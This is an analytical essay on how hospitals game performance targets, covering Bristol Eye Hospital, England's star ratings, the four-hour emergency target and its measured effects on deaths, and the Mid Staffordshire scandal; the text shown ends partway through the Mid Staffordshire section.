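# Gaming of hospital performance targets, from NHS waiting times to US readmission penalties, and what it predicts for clinical AI

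## Hospital targets and what counts as gaming them

Gaming a hospital target means improving the recorded number, such as a waiting time, in a way that defeats the target's purpose or harms care that isn't measured. Bristol Eye Hospital, part of Britain's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), is a clear example. In the early 2000s the government limited how long new patients could wait for a first outpatient appointment but set no target for follow-up visits. The hospital's clinical director, Richard Harrad, told a committee of MPs that it kept within the limit "at the expense of cancellation and delay of follow-up appointments". BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003) put the cancellations at more than 1,000 a month. Drawing on the committee's report, *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) states that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a consequence,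 and that the true number is probably higher.

The press exaggerated the case. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, records the committee's chair, Tony Wright, apologising to the hospital's medical director because the figure had grown in the retelling from tens of patients to hundreds and then thousands. The hospital did not need to falsify its figures, because new patients did get their appointments in time. The harm fell on patients already under its care.

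### Why governments set targets

A health ministry cannot watch every hospital, so it has to control them from a distance. Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist at the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, break this kind of control into three steps. First, the ministry sets a measurable target in advance. Second, someone measures each hospital's performance. Third, the measurement leads to consequences, which can be money, lighter inspection, public praise or dismissal.

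The consequences of missing a target seem to matter a great deal. From 1996 England asked its ambulance services to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. In 2002–03 the government made the same target a key part of a published rating, with managers' jobs at risk. By the end of that year the worst service was reporting nearly 70%.

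Managers had their own reasons to like targets. Without them, managers in public services usually face conflicting, half-stated objectives and fail whatever they do. A target at least makes clear what the job is. Ministers also favoured targets, agreeing 366 headline ones with the Treasury in 1998, though they had cut the number to 123 by 2002, according to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003). Government departments surveyed by the National Audit Office (2001) were already reporting difficulty in finding measures that would not encourage perverse behaviour.

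### Star ratings and the four-nation comparison

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published an annual star rating for each NHS trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals, or an ambulance or other local service). The rating combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score of zero to three stars. By the mid-2000s it covered about 600 organisations. Publication was meant to shame poor performers, whose chief executives also risked dismissal, while high performers earned more freedom from oversight. Bevan and Hood called the regime "targets and terror". From 2000 to 2003 Bevan led the contribution to the ratings by the Commission for Health Improvement, the health regulator at the time.

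The health services of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland grew from the same 1948 system as England's, and from 2000 their governments also raised health spending by unprecedented amounts and set similar goals. Unlike England, they published no ratings to name and shame hospitals and tied no direct sanctions to performance, which created a natural experiment. At the end of March 2003, almost no patients in England were recorded as waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

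That gap may be overstated. Much of the English data came from the same organisations that the ratings judged, and nobody audited it systematically. Only English managers risked being sacked over the figures, so any misreporting this encouraged would have made England in particular look better. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

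Three trusts in 41 is bad, but it looks too few to produce a difference of 10 to 22 percentage points. Later events also suggest that the targets worked. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* quotes the health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who found that the other governments had come round to waiting-time targets by 2005 and that waits then fell in each country. LSE wrote that document to demonstrate the influence of its own professor's research, so it had reason to put the case strongly. Even so, the targets most likely shortened long waits. Bevan and Hood say they do not know how far losses in care outside the targets offset the gains.

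England has since returned to a similar approach. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health and Social Care Secretary welcomes large fall in NHS dissatisfaction* (2026) announced a recovery programme for trusts at the bottom of new hospital league tables. The programme starts with five trusts and allows for changes of leadership. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) points to key flaws in how the tables work.

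### What a target covers and what it leaves out

Bevan and Hood divide everything a health service does into the part the government makes a priority and the part it leaves out. Some of the priority area has good measures, which work like dials because the number shows the state of the thing measured. A larger part has only poor measures, which they compare to tin openers, an image borrowed from earlier writers, because a bad number opens up questions that take an inquiry to answer. The rest of the priority area has no usable data.

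Waiting times come closest to a direct measure of performance. Crude death rates and readmission rates are only prompts for further investigation, because a hospital with sicker patients will tend to have worse figures however good its care. When England used star ratings, the NHS largely did not measure whether most treatments helped patients. The targets did not cover Bristol's follow-up appointments at all.

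A government that manages by targets assumes that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole, and that gaming will stay rare. The first assumption held up poorly for the star ratings. Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 comparison by Rowan and colleagues, who found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. A three-star trust could have a scandalously poor service, just as a trust with no stars could have an excellent one.

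The more awkward problem is what a ministry can conclude from a success. When a hospital reports that it has met its target, any of four things may have happened:

1. Care is as the ministry would wish, in the counted and the uncounted parts alike.
2. The counted care is good, but the hospital has paid for it with unacceptably poor care elsewhere.
3. The figures look fine, but what staff did to get them runs against the purpose of the target.
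4. The hospital missed the target and hid the fact, by exploiting loose definitions or by making up data.

The ministry receives the same report in every case. Which case is likely depends partly on who runs the hospitals, and Bevan and Hood distinguish four types of provider. "Saints" disclose their own failures unasked, as St George's in London did in 2000 when it twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures but don't doctor the data either, like Bristol Royal Infirmary, which made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery in the 1990s. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but game the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to cover their tracks. Bevan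 and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, the family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

The typology is probably the weakest part of the scheme. It sorts people by motive, while the evidence consists of acts, and Shipman was not responding to a target. Bevan and Hood concede that they cannot estimate how English providers divided among the types. They can say only that between 7% and 33% of organisations, depending on the study, appear to have gamed something. Their account of how the mix changes is more useful. When honest hospitals see their neighbours earn stars with doctored figures, they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some will start to game. Bevan and Hood liken this to Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives out good.

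They also take over three problems from the history of Soviet factories, whose managers worked to production targets for some 60 years.

Ratchet effects arise when a central authority bases next year's target on this year's result. Managers who easily beat the target would get a harder one, so they hold back. In a Soviet joke, a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%. Researchers found the same pattern in English health-care cost targets in the 1990s.

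Threshold effects arise when every organisation has the same target. Those below it have reason to improve, but those well above it have reason to let their performance slip towards it. English ambulance services improved until they reached the 75% target and then stopped, amid strong allegations that some had reached it by moving depots from the countryside into towns. Basing targets on past performance reduces threshold effects but worsens the ratchet effect, where organisations hold back to avoid a harder target later, and uniform targets do the reverse.

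Output distortion, the broadest of the three, occurs when an organisation meets a target by sacrificing something important that nobody measures, as Bristol Eye Hospital did.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Most writing on this subject draws on two general statements from the 1970s, which people often treat as one. The economist Charles Goodhart made one of them at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had each targeted the measure of the money supply that seemed most stably related to national income, and hence to inflation. The relationship then broke down, most severely for the measures they had chosen. Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

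Goodhart, in a later account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's 1997 restatement. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that writers have since interpreted the law even more broadly, and that the name now covers several distinct ways optimizing a metric can go wrong.

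At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out a law in his work on evaluating social programmes. The more a "quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the ..." it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. In some American forces, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. This made the clearance rate worthless as a measure and corrupted part of the justice system.

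Goodhart's law describes how a number stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell's law also predicts damage to the service itself, which grows with the weight that decisions place on the number. In Bristol, the hospital's waiting figure for new patients could have been accurate to the day, but a short first wait no longer indicated good eye care, as Goodhart's law would predict. Patients also lost their sight, which is the kind of damage Campbell's law predicts.

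Both laws describe tendencies. Neither implies that every target does more harm than good, and the waiting times of 2003 are some evidence against that claim. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to claim success, so they may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the result. Bevan and Hood suspect the same of the English government, which never looked very hard for gaming in the figures it was proud of.

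### The kinds of gaming

From here on, gaming means improving a measure in ways that defeat its purpose or worsen care that it leaves out, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. The definition excludes motive because outsiders usually can't see it. As a rough check, an improvement is probably honest if the hospital would still have good reason to make the change for its patients' sake once the counting stopped.

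Bunching is an excess of cases recorded just inside a threshold, compared with a smooth distribution. Bunching alone is not enough to identify its cause. The number of ambulance responses should fall unevenly as response times increase. Some English services instead showed a spike at eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. But crews who hurry when they have a minute left would also produce a spike. If a service is getting faster across the board, response times should also improve for calls that were never near the limit.

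Falsification is knowingly recording false information, such as a wrong date or time. The ambulance corrections count as falsification if the crews really arrived after eight minutes. Telling falsification from error takes an auditor with access to other records. The 2002 spot checks found mistakes at 19 trusts and deceit at three. An earlier audit found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following a bad procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

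Neglect of the unmeasured means moving effort from unmeasured to measured care. The reported figures may all be true, so checking them won't reveal the problem. Bristol's losses came to light through clinical incident forms, which were unrelated to the target.

Removal from the count means taking a case out of the measured group without treating it. This can be legitimate, because patients on a waiting list die, move away or have their operation elsewhere. It becomes gaming when the patient still needs the care. Something similar may happen when health services publish surgeons' death rates. Bevan and Hood report evidence, though only anecdotal, that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often stand to gain the most. With death rates of about 2%, one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year.

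Reclassification changes a patient's label to one that the measure does not count, while the care stays much the same. When English hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency admission, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. A subtler case comes from New Zealand, which in 2009 told hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within six hours. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* compares the reported length of stay at four hospitals with a total that includes time in short-stay units, which the reported figure left out. Reported stays kept falling through 2011 and 2012. Total stays fell from 2008 to 2010 and then stopped falling, and growing use of the short-stay units explained most of the difference. The four hospitals therefore made real improvements at first and reclassified patients later, a change that nobody could have seen from the reported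 figure alone.

### Two hard cases

In surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, hospital staff described managers bringing in extra staff for the period when the government measured emergency waits. Bevan and Hood list this as gaming without arguing why. Nobody lied, and patients who came in during that period presumably did get faster care. But the government was measuring a sample to learn about the rest of the year. If the extra staff left when the measuring ended, the sample no longer represented the rest of the year, and the hospital had defeated the purpose of the measure even if no patient was worse off. If the hospital kept them on, the same decision was an honest improvement. Some hospitals also cancelled planned operations during the measured period, which is ordinary neglect of what isn't measured, since surgical patients lost their operations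 so that the emergency figures would improve.

The other case is the government's target that every patient be able to see a family doctor (GP) within 48 hours. Practices that missed it faced a financial penalty, as Triggle (2005) reported for the BBC in *Why GPs dislike the 48-hour target*. Many practices responded by taking bookings only for the same day or the next. Anyone who wanted to come in a week's time had to ring back nearer the day, according to Ward in *The patient will see you now*. This helped practices meet the target because appointments that nobody could book earlier were still free when the 48-hour window opened.

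The practice became famous during the 2005 election campaign, when television audience member Diana Church described it to Prime Minister Tony Blair. *Blair tackled on 48 hour target* reports that he replied that this was news to him and conceded that such a reading of the target was "absurd". But Press Gazette reported that *Pulse*, a magazine for GPs, had run a story six months earlier in which the Department of Health described restricted booking as a big issue on its way.

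Refusing advance bookings to keep appointments free for urgent cases was gaming, even when the practice was sincere, because it neglected needs that the target did not measure. The doctors falsified no records, and they did what the target asked by keeping slots open for patients who fell ill on Monday and needed to be seen by Wednesday. But patients who needed a routine check, or notice to arrange time off work, were worse off. A practice could have served both groups, without gaming, by holding some slots for urgent cases and opening the rest for advance booking.

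The scale is harder to measure. *Patients 'guaranteed' advance GP bookings* reports a Healthcare Commission survey of 117,000 people, in which 30% could not arrange an appointment more than three days ahead. Without a figure from before the target, it is impossible to tell how many of them had this difficulty because of it. The Independent's *Targets for GPs to see patients within 48 hours may be scrapped* describes a proposal by the health secretary, John Reid, to change government payments so that GPs were rewarded for seeing patients on the day the patient asked for, whether that was the next day or the following week.

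## The four-hour emergency target and crowding before the deadline

England has judged its accident and emergency (A&E) departments by a four-hour limit since the early 2000s. The hospital must admit, transfer or discharge each patient within four hours of arrival. For patients who walk in, the clock starts when they first speak to the receptionist, and it keeps running through examination and treatment. A patient who sees a doctor after ten minutes but then waits five hours on a trolley for a bed therefore counts as a miss.

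The government announced the four-hour limit in 2000. The target was first set at 98% of patients, from December 2004, and was cut to 95% in November 2010 (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, 2019). The formal standard is still 95%, but since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service nationally, has set lower interim targets. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) lists these as 76% for March 2024, 78% for March 2025 and March 2026, and an average of 85% over 2028–29.

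Some managers lost their jobs for missing the target. During 2004–05 the government also offered hospitals extra money for investment if they met the target early. By 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week owed a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed past four hours, more than twice the $140 it earned on average for treating a patient. (Gruber and colleagues convert the sums to dollars.) The fine fell to about $170 in 2015. Hospitals reorganised their emergency departments around the four-hour limit. Most now employ someone to track how long each patient has been there, and their computer systems warn doctors when a patient is nearing the limit. One medical student wrote that a patient's name lights up on the screen after three hours.

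### Official waits and patients' accounts

In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in the emergency department. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the service. Bevan and Hood take both figures from a 2004 National Audit Office report. The auditors also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of stays were under four hours, but only 77% of patients in the health regulator's survey said theirs was. Some of that 19-point gap may have nothing to do with gaming, since people are poor at timing a wait and may start counting before they reach the reception desk. The auditors also found problems in how hospitals recorded time spent, often on computer systems older than the target.

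There was a similar gap two years earlier. In 2002–03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 acute trusts dealt with 90% of patients within four hours, while 69% of surveyed patients reported a visit that short. The share of patients reporting a visit within four hours therefore rose by eight percentage points between the two surveys. The surveys give little support to the official figure of 96%, but they are decent evidence that waits got shorter.

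Some hospitals achieved part of this by cancelling planned operations, relabelling trolleys as beds, and making patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. The crews looking after those patients could not answer other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a report of one case that ended in a death. The four-hour figure would not have included the time spent in ambulances or the delays to planned operations and other calls.

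### Telling faster work from altered records

Locker and Mason (2005), cited by Bevan and Hood, found that departures from emergency departments peaked at four hours. By 2011–13, more than 10% of patients at major departments left in the final ten minutes before the deadline, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where Hoe and Stoye worked, published this summary of the economists' research. Bunching before the deadline could mean that staff worked faster as it approached, or that somebody altered the times.

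The spike in ambulance response times at eight minutes is a useful comparison, because inspectors found that records there had been altered. Faster driving is an unlikely explanation, since a crew on its way to a cardiac arrest is presumably driving as fast as it safely can from the start and can't speed up much in the eighth minute. A spike that tall, with a shortage of calls just after it, suggests altered records.

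Ambulance services could also improve the figure without changing any response times, because the target applied only to calls graded as immediately life-threatening. The share of calls with that grade ranged from under 10% to over 50% between services. The rules were also unclear about when the clock started.

An emergency department has much more room than an ambulance crew to speed up as its deadline approaches. A patient at three and a half hours may be waiting for a test result, a senior doctor's opinion or a porter, and staff can hurry any of these if someone tells them to. Locker and Mason's peak was also much less pronounced than the ambulance peak. Emergency staff may therefore really have sped up before four hours, which ambulance crews probably didn't do before eight minutes.

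Gruber and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- **Final digits.** If nobody alters the records, each digit from 0 to 9 should end about a tenth of the recorded waits. A clerk who changes 247 minutes to 239 again and again will leave too many nines. Using this method, which Locker and Mason had developed, the economists judged that less than 1% of records were likely to be wrong.
- **Near misses.** In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and a sizeable share paid large penalties. A hospital that was willing to rewrite times could easily have closed such a small gap.
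- **Other outcomes.** Admissions and costs also jumped just before four hours. Changing a time on a screen does not put a patient in a bed.

The digit test is the weakest of the three, because invented times would pass it if they were varied enough. It is also a national average, so individual departments could still have falsified records, as staff at Stafford did. But the three checks together make it unlikely that falsification explains most of the national spike.

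### How bunching estimation works

Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect on patients using bunching estimation, a method that economists developed to study how people adjust their incomes around tax thresholds. It uses the parts of the distribution far from the threshold to estimate what the part near it would have looked like without the threshold. Ideally, they would have compared hospitals with and without the target, but it reached every English hospital at once. They also couldn't compare the same hospitals before and after, because they had no systematic data on waits from before the target came into force in 2004.

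Suppose that a department recorded these waits (the numbers are invented):

| Wait in minutes | Patients recorded | Patients expected from a smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161–180 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 181–200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 201–220 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 221–240 | 180 | 80 | +100 |
| 241–260 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 261–280 | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| 281–300 | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| 301–320 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

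The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort patients into groups by length of wait. Gruber and colleagues used ten-minute groups.
2. Mark off a window around the deadline in which the target could have changed waits. Here it runs from 181 to 300 minutes. In the real study it ran from 180 to 400.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the groups outside the window and extend it across the gap. This gives the expected column.
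4. Compare the two columns. The excess before the deadline should equal the shortage after it, because the target moves patients without creating any. The economists chose the window's upper edge so that the two matched.

In the example, 100 patients who would have stayed past four hours left in the 20 minutes before the deadline. If we use the midpoint of each group, 50 of them saved about 20 minutes, 30 about 40 and 20 about 60, an average of 34 minutes. The average saving across all 450 patients in the window is a little under eight minutes.

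Measuring the target's effect on treatment also requires accounting for which patients left just before the deadline. Suppose the department admitted 82 of the 180 patients who left between 221 and 240 minutes, or 46%. The smooth curve for admissions suggests that, without a target, 30% of patients leaving at that point would have been admitted. Part of the difference arises because the 180 include 100 patients who would otherwise have left later, and patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If 40% of those 100 would have needed admission anyway, the hospital would have admitted 64 of the 180 without the target: 24 of the original 80 and 40 of the other 100. It admitted 82, so the target caused 18 extra admissions.

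The economists call the rise from 30% to 36% (64 out of 180) a composition effect, because it comes only from a change in the mix of patients. The remaining ten percentage points are a distortion effect, meaning the target changed how the same patient was treated. They applied the same subtraction to tests, costs and deaths.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The example assumed that the 100 patients who left early were typical of everyone who would have stayed past four hours. Gruber and colleagues call this the no-selection assumption, and the result on deaths depends on it. If staff hurried healthier patients through, few of them would have died even without the target, and the calculation would wrongly count their survival as an effect of the target.

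The economists tested the assumption that the rushed patients were typical by looking at characteristics no hospital can change, such as age. The target can affect which patients leave before four hours, but not how old they are. If the assumption holds, the average age of patients leaving just before the deadline should match what the change in patient mix predicts. It was very close, and the small difference was not statistically significant. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, the economists add that they found no selection on predicted mortality either.

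This is a good test, but it covers only what hospitals record. A doctor at the bedside can see that one 70-year-old looks much sicker than another with the same diagnosis. If doctors used such impressions to choose whom to hurry, the age test would not detect it.

The method also assumes that the target made no difference to patients who would have left within three hours. That would be wrong if doctors had neglected quick cases to deal with patients near the deadline. The economists therefore checked whether new arrivals waited longer when many of the people ahead of them were close to four hours. New arrivals likely to leave early did not wait noticeably longer, but those likely to need three to four hours did, especially those likely to need more than three and a half. So doctors were taking time from some patients to get others out before the deadline. The method still works because both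 groups fall inside the window, but this is a drawback of having the same deadline for everyone.

### What the target did to patients

The data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Patients affected by the target spent 21 fewer minutes in the department, a fall of 8%. Those whose departures moved from after the four-hour deadline to before it spent 59 fewer minutes there on average.

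Doctors ordered more tests and, according to the IFS summary, admitted around 12% more patients. The extra patients received so little treatment on the wards that Gruber and colleagues think most were admitted only to stop the four-hour clock. This was gaming, since the hospital would have had no reason to admit them without the target. It also raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

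Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, from 9% of patients to 8.7% in the IFS summary. The percentage is smaller mainly because many more patients die over a year than over a month. The absolute benefit shrank only slightly, so the smaller percentage does not mean that most of the patients saved in the first month died soon afterwards. The IFS calculates that the one-year reduction amounts to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of treatments the NHS routinely buys.

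The journal version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), also reports the 21-minute figure, the increase in admissions and the 14% fall in deaths. The 5% rise in payments comes from the 2019 working paper and does not appear in the journal abstract.

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved lives, so the economists compared groups of patients to separate the two. The target's effect on waits varied with how severely ill patients were, but hardly with how full the wards were. Its effect on admissions varied with how full the wards were, not with severity. The reduction in deaths, like the effect on waits, varied with severity and not with how full the wards were, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. The economists acknowledge on VoxEU that this comparison does not itself prove cause.

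The pattern by diagnosis supports their reading. Deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and vascular disease, for whom an hour can matter, and the economists found no effect for several cancers. If doctors had only been hurrying the healthier patients, cancer patients should have appeared to benefit too.

The 14% estimate compares the emergency departments of 2011–13 with the same departments, staff and computers but no four-hour deadline. It does not compare them with the hospitals of 2000, and it leaves out harm to anyone outside the department, such as a surgical patient whose operation was cancelled. It also comes from a period when most hospitals were meeting the target. The exact figure deserves some caution, but the study is strong evidence that a target can distort doctors' decisions and still save lives.

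### Why studies of waits and deaths disagree

Gruber and colleagues found little consistent evidence in earlier research, from Britain or from other countries with similar targets, on how the targets affected patients' health. A simple before-and-after comparison could easily miss a real benefit. Only about 2% of emergency patients die within 30 days, so by the usual formula a study would need nearly 40,000 patients in each period to have a good chance of detecting a 14% fall in that death rate. Changes in staffing, spending and patient numbers over the same years could also hide an effect or create a false one.

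Studies that compare patients by how long they waited find much larger differences. In an Office for National Statistics analysis cited by the National Audit Office, people who spent 12 hours or more in the department were twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spent two. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for emergency doctors, estimates one extra death for every 72 patients who stay between eight and 12 hours. *The State of Emergency Medicine in England* estimates that long waits were associated with 15,860 excess deaths in 2025, up from 1,657 in 2015.

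These comparisons have the opposite weakness. Patients who need to be admitted are sicker and also wait longer. In Gruber and colleagues' data, admitted patients spent an average of 223 minutes in the department, against 155 for all patients, and 5% of them died within 30 days, against 2% of all patients. Longer waits would therefore be associated with more deaths even if waiting were harmless. Researchers can adjust for age and diagnosis, but not for everything that made a patient ill.

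The two kinds of study also look at different waits. Bunching estimation covers patients who would have stayed between four and about six and a half hours, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from overnight waits in a corridor. The results are reasonably consistent where the ranges overlap. RCEM (2024) describes a study in which harm began at around five hours, within the range where Gruber and colleagues found that shorter waits prevented deaths. Waiting probably kills some patients, but the death totals for very long waits are much less certain than their precision suggests.

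### The target in late 2026

The NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. By December 2019, before the pandemic, performance had fallen to 79.8%. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, suggested that the target was likely to be scrapped, and 14 trusts tested average waits as a replacement. The IFS warned against a proposal to set deadlines only for named emergencies such as strokes. The existing target seemed to work partly because it sped up care for seriously ill but undiagnosed patients, and a list of conditions would leave them out.

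The target remained, but performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 before recovering to 74.9% in 2025–26. In March 2026 it reached 77.1%, just short of the interim level. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) reports that 5,462,182 of 7,268,445 patients were dealt with within four hours between June and August. This was a record number, though the 75% share was far below the highest recorded.

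The overall figure combines very different services. In 2025–26 the major departments, which take the most serious cases, dealt with 60.9% of patients within four hours. Urgent treatment centres for minor injuries and single-specialty units, such as those for eyes, dealt with about 96% or more. The gap between the best and worst trusts' major departments has also widened. They ranged from 74% to 99% in 2011–12 and from 44% to 92% in 2025–26.

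Very long waits have grown most. The share of patients who spent 12 hours or more in the department rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025–26. The National Audit Office estimates, from unvalidated data, that more than 500,000 patients stayed over 24 hours in 2025. NHS England set its first numerical limit on 12-hour waits in 2025, at no more than 10% of visits. The NHS met it, but RCEM points out that the figure was already about 10% in 2024, so this required little improvement.

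RCEM argues that the lower four-hour targets have made this worse. In *Capital Incentive Schemes*, an analysis for the college, Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025) write that a low target encourages trusts to concentrate on patients they can deal with quickly, while those who need a bed may wait more than 12 hours. Adrian Boyle, the college's president, told The Independent that the 78% threshold was "effectively neglecting our oldest and sickest patients".

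The figures support the college's argument. There were 28 million visits in 2025–26, and in about 4.8 million of them the patient needed a bed. A 95% target allows 1.4 million patients to stay past four hours, so hospitals can meet it only by finding beds in time for most of the people they admit. A 78% target allows about 6.2 million, so the NHS could in principle meet it even if every admitted patient waited longer than four hours.

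It is harder to show that hospitals have acted on this incentive. Some evidence comes from the £150 million NHS England offered for buildings and equipment in 2024–25, part of it for trusts with the best or most improved four-hour figures in March 2025 alone. One trust rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell more steeply than any other leading trust. Three trusts that had climbed into the top ten had dropped out by April. The rules also let some trusts count patients from minor injury units along with those from their major departments, which improved their figures without any change in the departments the money was meant for.

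Better weather is very unlikely to explain a jump of 21 points in a month. But Boothman and colleagues found no convincing effect on the national figure. It rose by 1.6 points between February and March 2025, but it had risen by 1.9 points between December 2024 and January 2025 with no obvious link to a reward. The scheme probably led a few trusts to make a short push for the money, while most did not change. In 2026 NHS England offered £80 million on stricter terms. RCEM (2026) describes one route to the money that required 90% of patients to leave major departments within four hours and fewer than 5% to stay for 12 hours. These terms make it harder to qualify by speeding up only the easy cases.

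The gap in waits between patients who go home and patients who need a bed has widened. According to RCEM (2025), patients who need admission have always been more likely to face a very long wait, but the likelihood has tripled in the last few years. RCEM reported that in one month of early 2026, the four-hour figure for major departments was 59.4%, up from 58.4% a year earlier, while a record number of patients waited over four hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them.

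This pattern could arise because hospitals favoured the less ill or because they had run out of beds. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* examines 972 of the longest waits at Homerton, a hospital in east London. In board discussions there, the waits were mainly linked to delays in moving patients through and out of the hospital. One bed in six held a patient who was well enough to leave but had nowhere suitable to go.

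The National Audit Office also emphasises beds most, and it does not accuse hospitals of favouring any patients. Average bed occupancy rose from 87% in 2011–12 to 92% in 2025–26. In April 2026, patients who no longer needed hospital care accounted for 14.7% of bed days. The number of hospital doctors grew by 34% between 2021 and 2025, but waits did not improve to match, which is what one would expect if the shortage were later in a patient's path through the hospital.

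Both explanations are probably true, though the shortage of beds probably matters more. A manager who cannot find a bed for a patient with pneumonia can still send home a patient with a sprained wrist at three hours and fifty minutes, which helps the hospital reach the 78% level. NHS England estimates that performance might return to 95% if hospitals had between 115,000 and 120,000 beds, compared with about 103,000 now. It has not worked out what the extra beds would cost. Even if it meets its next goal, 85% by 2028–29, 4.2 million patients a year could still stay past four hours, nearly as many as need a bed.

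## Mid Staffordshire and the neglect of unmeasured care

Critics of hospital targets often point to Stafford Hospital, a small general hospital in the English Midlands. Between about 2005 and 2009, many of its patients went without food, water, pain relief or help getting to the toilet. During those years, the trust that ran the hospital, Mid Staffordshire, balanced its books and won more independence from government.

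The Healthcare Commission, the health regulator, began to investigate Mid Staffordshire in spring 2008 because emergency patients there seemed to be dying at a high rate. Its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) drew on more than 300 interviews and the case notes of 30 patients who had died. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the investigators, 99 were critical. People with a complaint are more likely to make contact, but the trust had also scored in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions in a 2007 national survey of inpatients.

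Robert Francis, a senior barrister, then led two inquiries. The first reported in 2010 and focused on patients' experiences and how the trust was run. The second reported in 2013 and examined why so many outside bodies had failed to protect patients.

### Basic care and the cuts

Francis (2010), in *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, was struck by how many of the complaints were about basic nursing rather than difficult medicine. Of the 33 cases he heard in oral evidence, 22 included serious concerns about help with using the toilet. Staff left patients on commodes or in soiled sheets for long periods, and some families took the sheets home to wash. Staff also put meals out of patients' reach and later took them away uneaten. One patient had a series of falls that nobody saw, and the last was fatal.

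The wards usually had too few nurses. In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, including a planned surplus of £1 million. It cut more than 150 posts, many of them nurses, although its staffing was already comparatively low. Between 2005 and 2008 it also closed more than 100 beds, 18% of the total. In December 2006 a new director of nursing saw that the trust needed to review its staffing. The review took until March 2008 and showed that the trust had been short of nurses when it made the cuts.

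The board wanted Mid Staffordshire to become a foundation trust, a status that gives a hospital more freedom from ministers. Bidgood (2013), in *NHS standards*, dates the decision to 2005 and notes that applicants had to show strong finances and meet targets such as those for waiting times. The trust won the status in February 2008, weeks before the regulator's investigation began. The board said its top priority was patient safety, but the Healthcare Commission concluded from the board's actions that its top priority was foundation status.

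### The emergency department

The four-hour limit did its most direct harm in the emergency department. There were too few nurses to assess patients on arrival, so receptionists with no clinical training did it from a desk where they could not see the waiting room. Junior doctors with little supervision came under pressure to make decisions before the deadline. The hospital also took doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were close to the four-hour limit.

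Staff moved some patients to a separate area, the clinical decision unit, to "stop the clock". Nobody was responsible for that area, so patients there went without proper monitoring.

Staff told Francis that they feared losing their jobs if they missed the target, and he found "persuasive evidence" of attempts to fabricate records. In 2013 the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which regulates nurses, struck off two senior nurses from the department for falsifying waiting times.

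Falsifying waiting times probably did less harm than meeting the target by taking doctors away from very sick patients. A nurse who records a wait of four hours and twenty minutes as three hours and fifty-eight hides the delay but does not lengthen it. Taking the doctor away can do the patient real damage, even if every recorded time is correct.

### The number of deaths

In 2009 newspapers began to report that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily at Stafford. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) still referred to "up to 1200 deaths" three years after Francis had rejected any such number.

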